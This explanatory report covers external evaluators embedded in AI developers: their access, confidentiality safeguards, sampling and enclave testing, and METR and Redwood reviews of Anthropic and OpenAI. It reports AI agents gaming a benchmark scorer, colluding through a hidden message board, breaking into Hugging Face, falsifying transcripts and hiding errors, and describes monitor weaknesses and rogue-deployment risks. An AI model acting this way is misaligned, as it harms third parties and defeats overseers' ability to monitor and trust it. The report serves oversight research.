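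Supervision and separate rooms protect against accidental disclosure. An evaluator on the way to an interview about monitoring might otherwise pass a whiteboard showing the design of the next model. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators and keeping them away from operations unrelated to the assessment. Escorting evaluators through the corridors makes sense, but an escort in an interview might discourage an engineer from saying that a manager ignored a warning. OpenAI's list of approved employees can also discourage people from speaking, even when no escort is present, because an employee with a complaint may not want Apollo to tell the company about the conversation. Apollo must also keep a record of its formal interviews, which protects both sides in a dispute about what someone said but could make people more guarded.

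Before evaluators arrive, OpenAI reviews each proposed member of Transluce's team and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This can keep out a spy, or someone with a financial interest in a rival. A developer could also use the review to reject an evaluator who had been particularly critical. This would be harder to do unnoticed if developers could reject people only on stated grounds and had to give the evaluator the reason.

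A developer can sometimes restrict its most sensitive material to a few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to part of the team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This reduces the number of people who could leak it, but the rest of the team has to accept their colleagues' judgment on a point that may decide the whole assessment. If only one evaluator has seen the evidence, the others can't catch that person's mistakes.

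A contract may impose a cooling-off period, which requires an evaluator to wait before taking a job at a competing developer, so that what they remember is less useful by the time they arrive. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period for people who leave a developer to become evaluators, because they might otherwise assess their own work or that of close friends. OpenAI's rules for the November pilots include both disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods make recruitment harder, because few people have the necessary skills and some will turn down an evaluation job that would keep them out of the industry afterwards.

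A ban on working at two developers at once protects against a quicker leak. An evaluator who spends Monday at one company and Tuesday at its rival can give away a method unintentionally by asking why the rival doesn't use it. But someone who knows both companies' monitoring systems is also well placed to notice that one is weaker. A ban on whole organisations would force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, since it has agreements with both. If the ban covered only individuals, METR could send separate teams, as long as it had enough staff and kept the teams' confidential information apart.

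### Answering questions without showing the data

A query system can let an evaluator learn from a developer's records without seeing them. For example, the evaluator might ask how often reviewers closed a serious flag within a minute. The system searches the logs inside the developer's network and returns only the count. For questions that need judgment, such as whether an agent was trying to conceal something, an AI model can read the transcripts and return a summary. Anthropic Insights answers queries without showing the raw data, and Brundage and colleagues propose AI summaries for material that is too sensitive to share directly.

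Totals can still reveal secrets. Suppose a company has 40 teams, one of which is working on an unannounced model. An evaluator asks for the number of flags across all 40 teams and gets 212, then asks about the other 39 and gets 209. The secret team therefore had three flags. The system can prevent this by refusing queries that differ by only one team, or by adding a small random number to each total, say between -5 and 5, so that the two answers no longer reveal the exact number.

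These protections work worst for rare events, which are often the ones that matter most in safety. If an agent escaped from its sandbox in one of a million sessions, adding a random number between minus five and five to the reported count could easily hide the escape. The evaluator needs an exception for serious incidents, or permission to read those records on site.

The evaluator also has to check that the system's answers are right. A summarising model may overlook the behaviour under investigation, and the developer may have trained that model. One remedy is to let the evaluator read a random sample of the original records. Suppose the system reports no concealment, and the evaluator reads 100 randomly chosen sessions and finds none either. If the true rate were 3%, the probability of 100 clean sessions would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%, so the evaluator can be fairly confident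 that the rate is below 3%. But the rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 cases in a million sessions.

### Running a test in sealed hardware

Sometimes both sides have something to hide. The developer doesn't want to hand over its model's weights, and the evaluator doesn't want to reveal its test questions. They can use a secure enclave, a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. A test could run as follows:

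1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program and inspect its code. The program will put the questions to the model, mark the answers and output a single score.
2. They load the program into the enclave.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
4. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on. The developer then sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, encrypted so that only the program in the enclave can read them.
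5. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else.

The developer learns how its model did without seeing the questions, and the evaluator never has the weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the computation took just over a minute for a confidential biosecurity benchmark using a dataset called MEL-bio.

Agreeing on the output in advance limits how much can leak. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries less than seven bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. That is far too little to reconstruct a model's weights, but someone could write the program so that the score encodes a small secret, such as the number of layers in the model. The developer therefore has to inspect the code and may limit the number of runs.

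Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from enclaves by measuring signals such as timing and power use. The evaluator also has to know that the weights in the enclave belong to the model the company actually uses, because the company could submit a safer version. An embedded evaluator could check this by comparing a fingerprint of the tested weights with one taken from the company's running systems. An enclave also runs only the program that the two sides agreed on, so if the score is strange, the evaluator can't look at the answers to find out why unless the program allows it.

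### The evaluator's secrets

Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret because a developer that sees them in advance can train the model to answer them, which makes the score a poor guide to how the model will respond to other questions. This can also happen by accident, as it did when benchmarks leaked into training data. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, keeps reserve sets of prompts for its AILuminate benchmark so that it can replace the ones in use. According to MINT Research, three researchers at Google DeepMind wrote of another safeguard that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by government bodies.

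An embedded evaluator needs to conceal its searches as well as its questions. If it uses a company laptop to search the logs for one agent, the company may work out what the evaluator suspects before it has interviewed anyone. Staff could then prepare their answers, or fix the problem and describe it as an old one. But developers need some record of what evaluators open, in case of theft. One compromise would be to give that record to a security officer who has no part in the assessment and who may not share it with the teams being assessed unless there is evidence of a leak.

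## What an evaluator must know to judge a safety decision

Suppose a developer has trained a new model, and on 10 March its head of research approves the model for 500 of the company's engineers to use as a coding agent. The agents can change the company's own code, and a monitor (a second AI model) reads what they do and flags anything suspicious. The example is imaginary, but real developers have to make this kind of decision about new models.

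To judge whether the head of research was right, an external evaluator needs seven pieces of information.

| Information | Where to find it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim that the model is safe enough for this use | The risk report | Ask what observation would prove the claim false |
| The rule for judging the claim | The safety framework and internal policies in force that day | Compare dated versions |
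| The evidence for the claim | Test results, transcripts and agents' logs | Repeat some tests and read the original records |
| Tests that staff never ran, or ran and left out | Test plans and the record of every evaluation job on the company's computers | Match the jobs against the results in the risk report |
| Dissent among staff | Messages, minutes and interviews | Ask several people separately and look for documents from the time |
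| Who decided, and when | The approval record | Compare its date with the log of the model's first use |
| What would reverse the decision | Written conditions for stopping, and incident plans | Look at what staff did when an earlier model met a condition |

### Working through the approval

A claim is useful to an evaluator only if some observation could show it is false. The imaginary company's claim that its monitor will flag at least 90% of serious misconduct by agents is more useful than a claim that the model is safe, which is too vague to refute. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make about whether its models work against it. One is that no model ever attempted subversion during internal use, which a single genuine attempt would refute.

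Under the company's policy, no more than 50 people may use a new model until the monitor has flagged 90% of staged attacks, in which staff tell an agent to misbehave to test the monitor. The evaluator needs the policy as it stood on 10 March, because an approval that violated that version might comply with a later one.

In the latest tests, the monitor flagged 46 of 50 staged attacks, or 92%. Two more misses would have put it below the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, says that assessors tend to repeat tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A repeat may give a different score, since the same model can behave differently from one run to the next. The evaluator also has to ask whether staged attacks resemble real misconduct, because an agent pursuing its own goal might be subtler than one told to misbehave.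 Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary more as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents.

The risk report leaves out an earlier round of tests that appears in the record of evaluation jobs. In that round the monitor flagged only 41 of 50 attacks, which brings the total for both rounds to 87 out of 100, below the threshold. Staff say they dropped the earlier round because some attacks relied on a tool the agents no longer have. That could be a good reason, but the evaluator has to find out whether the nine missed attacks were the ones that used the tool, and whether staff decided to drop the round before or after they saw the score.

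Tests that nobody ran are harder to notice. The evaluator can look for them by comparing the company's list of risks with its list of tests, which might show, for example, that staff never tested several agents working together. Other tests are inconclusive. Anthropic gave Apollo one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second one two days later. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo could not properly evaluate the model's alignment, and gave the model's awareness of being tested as a reason. If a risk report listed only failures, readers could mistake an inconclusive test like this for a pass.

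One engineer had objected in a staff channel that the missed attacks were realistic. The engineer may have been wrong, but the evaluator should find out whether the head of research saw the objection and how the company answered it. Interviews help if staff feel free to talk. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. A fired OpenAI employee said that his former colleagues were afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Evaluators also need written evidence, because people misremember and some have grudges. Apollo has a further reason to look for documents. Its terms with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, let it publish information from conversations with employees only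 if it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

The approval is dated 10 March, but according to the logs, 120 engineers were using the model on 3 March. The company had therefore broken its own limit of 50, and the head of research approved a use that had already begun. The head of research is also responsible for launching products on time, and so had a reason to prefer the better of the two scores.

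Finally, the policy says that the company will suspend a model after a serious incident, but it doesn't define a serious incident or say who can order the suspension. An evaluator could hardly tell whether the company had kept this promise. It would be much easier to check a rule that the security officer on duty must suspend all agents if one of them disables its monitor.

### Three separate tasks

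An evaluator could use this information to review the company's own case, build an independent one, or check that the company followed its stated procedure. Each task would uncover different faults in the approval.

A reviewer of the company's case looks for gaps between the evidence and the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum lists common errors, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or dismissing results that contradict the conclusion. Here, a reviewer would object that a good score on staged attacks doesn't establish that the monitor will catch 90% of real misconduct. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this kind of review for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal risk report and called their work "relatively lightweight".

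Such a review needs little access and can improve a weak argument before anyone relies on it. But a reviewer who saw only the imaginary company's risk report would not learn about the discarded tests or the engineer's objection. The Frontier Model Forum adds that documents describe a system's intended design, which may differ from how the system works in practice.

Evaluators build an independent case by choosing their own methods and reaching their own conclusion about the risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an example. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. At the imaginary company, evaluators would write their own attacks and might find that the monitor catches only 70% of them.

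External evaluators could overlook the attack that matters most because they know the systems less well than the staff do. They also depend on the company for much of their information. A deceptive model that recognises their tests could mislead them, as Apollo Research (2026) warns. Even with excellent tests, they might conclude that a model was safe to use without noticing that staff had started using it a week early.

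An evaluator who checked procedure would find the early use almost at once by comparing the approval with the logs. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with requirements such as publishing a safety framework. However, a company can comply fully with a bad rule, and if this company's policy had required the monitor to flag only half of staged attacks, the monitor would have easily passed both rounds of tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to compare a company's practices with regulations and the industry's best practice as well as with its own policies. This will help more once the industry has agreed on standards. The Frontier Model Forum says technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities do not exist yet.

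The tasks can give conflicting results. If the company broke its limit of 50 but the monitor then caught 99% of the evaluators' own attacks, the early use was improper but probably did little harm. The evaluator should report both facts, because the same disregard for the rule could be dangerous with a more capable model.

### Why selected evidence misleads

A risk report can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test. If staff run 20 independent versions of the test, the chance that the model passes at least one is 1 - 0.95^20, or about 64%. Someone who sees only one passing result and doesn't know about the other versions will think the evidence is far stronger than it is.

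Staff can do this without meaning to deceive anyone. They have good reason to drop faulty tests, but they may search harder for faults when they dislike the result.

A developer also selects evidence when it limits what outsiders may examine. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI restricted METR's investigation after the Hugging Face break-in to the week of the attack, although OpenAI's agents had been breaking into systems for two months. OpenAI's own report touched on the whole two months, but in less depth. With a narrow scope, investigators who have only a few days can study the worst events properly, but records from the last week of an episode are weak evidence of how it started.

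When a company chooses which records evaluators see, any misconduct they find is still real, but if they find none, they have learned very little about the records they didn't see.

### How many sessions to read

Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing records at random themselves. As an illustration, suppose that one agent session in 2,000 contains serious misconduct. The chance that a randomly drawn session is clean is 1,999 in 2,000. To get the chance that several sessions are all clean, the evaluator multiplies this number by itself once for each session. If p is the share of sessions with misconduct and n is the number drawn, the chance of seeing at least one bad session is:

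1 - (1 - p)^n

With p at one in 2,000, the formula gives these results:

| Sessions drawn at random | Chance of seeing at least one with serious misconduct |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 63% |
| 6,000 | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of misconduct, an evaluator needs to read roughly 3/p randomly chosen sessions, where p is the fraction of sessions that contain misconduct. If one session in a million did, the evaluator would have to read about three million, so random reading is a poor way to find very rare disasters. Evaluators should also read the sessions that the monitor flagged, where misconduct is more likely, though those sessions won't show how common misconduct is overall.

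The guarantee is lost if the developer picks the sessions. If the monitor has flagged every bad session, and the developer sends only unflagged ones because its staff are still investigating the flagged ones, the evaluator could read every session it receives without finding any misconduct.

The list of sessions also has to be complete. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. A random sample of monitored sessions would have missed the rest. An evaluator can check the list against the usage records of the computers that run the model. Agents might also tamper with the records. In October 2026 METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure,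 because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

Even with a perfect sample, somebody has to recognise the misconduct in it. At ten minutes a session, reading 6,000 sessions would take 1,000 hours, or about a month for METR's six people at Anthropic. Evaluators therefore use AI models to do much of the reading. In the Hugging Face investigation, the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed these models. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous". Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that such tools also need evaluation. One way is to add known cases of misconduct to the sample and count how many the tool finds. If it misses half, the chance of spotting a bad session among 6,000 falls from 95% to 78%, and the evaluator needs about 12,000 sessions to get back to 95%.

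### Finding out why a model misbehaved

Suppose the evaluators find a session in which an agent switched off its monitor. The head of research has to decide whether to suspend the model, and that decision depends largely on why the agent did it. Clearer instructions may be enough if the agent misread an ambiguous one, but if training rewarded it for getting around obstacles, it will probably do something similar elsewhere.

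On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed a way to investigate such questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

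Investigators would first establish what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether several copies of a model colluded, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. METR wants them to then look for the cause by finding out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly, and to assess whether the developer's planned remedy would address that cause.

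METR says this requires investigators to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with AI classifiers, which could count how often similar incidents occurred during training. METR would ideally add ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. If a model trained without certain exercises doesn't disable monitors, those exercises probably contributed to the behaviour.

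Training records can reveal things that a test of the finished model might miss. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users.

Developers could do much of this work themselves, and they know their training methods best. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that outsiders have an advantage because detecting scheming takes skills that developers don't need to build products. An evaluator can build one team with these skills and use it at several companies. But those companies would have to agree to take part, and training methods are among their most closely guarded secrets.

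### Evidence that arrives too late

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. If the evaluators at the imaginary company report in June, they will be too late to affect the approval of 10 March, but they can still help the company decide whether to keep using the model and how to decide about the next one.

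Real assessments have had similar delays. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system*, METR and Redwood examined the system as it stood on 21 July 2026 and published a summary on 22 October. By then, OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model in internal use might start running copies of itself without the company's knowledge, or corrupt the training of its successor. Suspending the model later would not remove the copies or repair the successor.

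Evaluators could work to a regular schedule instead of waiting for a release. METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of one model at its public release. Brundage and colleagues suggest varying the schedule according to how fast things change, with periodic reviews of a company's governance and safety culture, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and continuous automated checks on software settings.

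Earlier evidence can also be unreliable, because a checkpoint from the middle of training may behave differently from the finished model. A test in February might reveal little about the model that engineers use in March. But a company that held back each finished model for a three-month assessment might fall behind its competitors, and its own safety researchers would have to do without the new model while they waited.

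The imaginary company could reduce this conflict by keeping to its own limit. If 50 engineers each ran 12 sessions a day for ten working days, they would produce 6,000 sessions. Evaluators who read them all would have the 95% chance in the earlier example, if misconduct was as common as in later use and they recognised it when they saw it. The head of research could then use this evidence to decide about the other 450 engineers.

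The company still has to decide whether to allow the first 50 sessions. Apollo's claim that a model never attempted subversion during internal use can't be supported by evidence until somebody has used the model internally. The company has to base this decision on tests alone, so it should settle beforehand what would make it stop.

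## What the first assessments inside AI companies could see and what they found

Most public knowledge of assessments inside AI companies comes from one evaluator, METR. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, an assessment covering four companies, and the results of three projects carried out in the offices of Anthropic or OpenAI. Redwood Research took part in both projects at OpenAI. METR wrote most of the public accounts of this work itself, under agreements that gave the companies some say over what it published.

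### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage risk as practice for obligations that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. Anthropic defined sabotage as a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk was very low, but not fully negligible, for the models Anthropic had already released.

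According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff could read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 was below a higher threshold for autonomy. They spent about ten weeks on the review and asked Anthropic questions in a shared Slack channel and on calls.

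METR also made a checklist of the assumptions its conclusions would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. Several concerned the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model during training for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing down the plan, which makes its chain of thought much less informative. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, but an evaluator who accepted it would have passed the mistake on to the public.

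METR then tried to check Anthropic's answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen the completed checklist, so that they couldn't simply repeat the official version. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. The procedure was sensible, but one interview is a weak check. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into its newer models.

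In the end METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had addressed many of the others. The main remaining disagreement was about hidden reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue misaligned aims with little deliberation and without mentioning them in its chain of thought, though it considered this unlikely.

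The next review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, took a month. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators say they asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. They also saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. They considered all five removals reasonable, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. They said the removed text had not greatly influenced their conclusions.

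Answers to their questions were sometimes more revealing than the hidden passages. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention, but it privately told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more suspicious that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected problems.

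METR could have made one of its main criticisms using only public information. To argue that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could become a replacement within three months. According to the public system card, five of the 16 had originally said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought that the follow-up might have put pressure on them, and that a small survey would not reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

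METR again agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR also wrote that its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Nobody had that evidence when Anthropic decided to release the model, and METR would have been less confident without it.

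METR's *Updates* (2026) lists three more reviews in 2026. In May, METR reviewed the automated AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic's August report covered three threats in 186 pages (*Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, 2026). METR published its reviews of the misalignment section on 20 October and the automated research section on 5 November. It did not publish a review of the section on chemical and biological weapons, which is further from its expertise.

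### One assessment of four companies

METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report*. It wanted to find out whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

METR assessed whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. Agents had the means if they were capable of the necessary actions, a motive if they might attempt them, and an opportunity if the company's safeguards might fail to stop them. METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to create one that could withstand serious efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the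 exercise in late 2026.

METR could run its own tests on the models the companies shared, but most of its information about how they monitored agents came from the companies themselves. Only at Anthropic had someone from METR tested part of the monitoring from the inside. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so its public conclusion was about the industry, and readers can't tell whose safeguards were weakest. Each company received a private report, but none had to answer in public for a verdict on its own safeguards. Readers also can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out, because each could withdraw without anyone outside knowing.

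### Testing the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI

The test at Anthropic was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. David Rein of METR spent three weeks there in early 2026 examining some of the systems that monitor and restrict the company's agents. He had substantial access to internal systems and information, and Anthropic's staff answered his questions and gave him feedback throughout.

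METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar assessment from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. CNA reports that OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and that they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary.

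In both exercises, the researchers found previously unknown weaknesses that could have let agents do things without the company noticing.

It is less clear how much danger these weaknesses posed. At Anthropic, Rein acted as a misbehaving model and could defeat the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR noted that he had planned his attacks in private. If the monitors had been able to read his notes, as they can read a model's chain of thought, they would have caught him almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very hard for a current model to do the same. This is reassuring only as long as models have to write out such plans to carry them out. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR had complained that Anthropic had not directly measured whether they do.

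According to 4o4-ai's *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*, an unofficial summary of the exercise, METR said that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 and that Anthropic had since patched some of them.

OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring system while the evaluators worked, so they were assessing a system that was still changing. The company later said that it had patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards. Neither team stayed long enough to find out whether the companies' new arrangements were any better.

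### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI exercise began eight days after the last significant attack in a much more serious episode. In late June 2026, agents in OpenAI's tests had gained administrator access to an internal server that supplied them with software. Their heavy use of the server caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and replaced the server with a fresh copy. On 7 July it approved a restart.

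OpenAI then launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that agents cannot break into 30% to 40% of the target programs in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

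OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but the agents found a way to leave messages on the internal server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July, and got into its production systems.

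The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Within hours, they had figured out how to produce the flags, but they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not using such a check. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had, without attacking anyone.

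### Six days of investigation

On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on an investigation limited to seven questions. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, on OpenAI's premises for six days in all, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports. The three were to find out which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, and whether they had collaborated or concealed their actions. At OpenAI's request, they also asked whether the benchmark had contributed.

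Other questions were out of scope, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies would help. The investigators also had to exclude the agents' break-ins to OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more along with the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI invited them back after they told it that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how much was missing.

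On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of these to a transcript they had been given. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

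This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and judged that agents in the collection had probably written another six. They also learned from the larger collection, but not until the third visit, that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, the public report would not have mentioned the falsification.

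The investigators still had no direct access to the data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for what they wanted. They also couldn't query the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Locking the model away was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the investigators could not test whether the model would do the same or worse in similar situations. The Decoder reported that METR's proposal of 28 July, the day before the agreement, had called for such tests. METR had transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but it did not have the model or the training data.

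The transcripts were also far too long for the three investigators to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators didn't have time to read all of it properly.

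The investigators caught several errors by the analysis agents. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents were also too credulous. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description, and the write-up did not make clear that the description was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

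Some of METR's findings are therefore more certain than others. The figure of about 1,200 agents (Axios wrote of "thousands") comes largely from a text search that anyone with the data could repeat. The figure of about 700 attackers depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol classified the transcripts. Conclusions about why the agents acted as they did are the least certain, because they rely on passages that the analysis agents selected and often summarised. The investigators checked some of these passages by hand, but many made little sense without the surrounding context.

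In one of the more worrying results, a search for agents that had tried to warn a human about what was happening found none, though the idea came up briefly in between three and six of them. Because of the problems with the analysis, the search could have missed an agent that raised the alarm, but the result gives developers little reason to expect that one agent will report another.

OpenAI published its own report on the incident on 26 August, the same day as METR's. OpenAI's report drew partly on the investigation, but METR did not see the report beforehand or check its claims.

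One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong post of the investigators' findings, accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted companies to give a neutral body, by law if necessary, the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash.

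The complaint that the scope was too narrow is fair, since OpenAI excluded most of the questions about its own conduct. But METR praised OpenAI for letting outsiders in while the company's own inquiry was still going on, and for supplying more data when they pointed out gaps. A company determined to control the result could have refused the second and third visits, leaving METR to publish a much weaker report.

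### What came of the findings

The weaknesses in the monitoring systems would have been very hard to find without access to the companies' real infrastructure. The account of the Hugging Face attack also depended on internal records, because Hugging Face could see what had happened on its own systems but not the agents' reasoning or most of their messages to each other.

Other findings required less access. METR needed confidential answers to its questions about chain-of-thought training, but it could ask them without being in Anthropic's offices. The objection to the survey of 16 employees came from a public document. METR also found signs of misbehaviour in its own tests of Opus 4.6. It caught 19 attempts to cheat, compared with 5 by the previous model, although it hadn't tested the two in exactly the same way.

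Evaluators have rarely confirmed what the companies did in response:

| Assessment | The company's response | Independent check of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the report on Opus 4 and 4.1 | Corrected its account of training and revised the report | METR read the revised report |
| Review of the report on Opus 4.6 | Revised the report | METR read the revised report and withdrew eight objections |
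| *Frontier Risk Report* | No specific change known | None known |
| Exercise at Anthropic | Patched some of the weaknesses | No published retest known |
| Exercise at OpenAI | Said it had patched all weaknesses affecting production safeguards | METR and Redwood had not verified the patches |
| Hugging Face investigation | Published its own report and planned remedies | The remedies were out of scope |

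The clearest checks were of documents, because METR could read the next draft to see whether Anthropic had improved an argument. To check a patch, METR would have had to return and attack the system again. Patches need this testing because they can fail or create a new weakness elsewhere. A return visit of a few days would cost much less than the original exercise, and the same researchers would already know what to try.

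There is no public evidence that any of these assessments changed a decision to train, use or release a model. OpenAI paused some of its work on models in August, while the investigators were still revising their report, but the cyberattack abilities of its upcoming model Astra gave it a separate reason to do so.

The published assessments provide little evidence of how a company would respond to an evaluator who objected to a launch, because none of them tested this. METR published its reviews of the reports on Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 after Anthropic had released those models. METR deliberately separated the *Frontier Risk Report* from any release, and the two monitoring exercises were meant to find weaknesses.

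The investigators at OpenAI came closest to examining an internal safety decision with the approval of 7 July. OpenAI knew by then that agents had gained administrator access to the server. It restarted the tests two days after opening a security investigation, and agents from those tests attacked Hugging Face. Someone must have judged that the new server made it safe to continue, but none of the seven questions covered who made that judgment, what evidence they had, or whether anyone objected.

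## Incentives of evaluators, developers and employees

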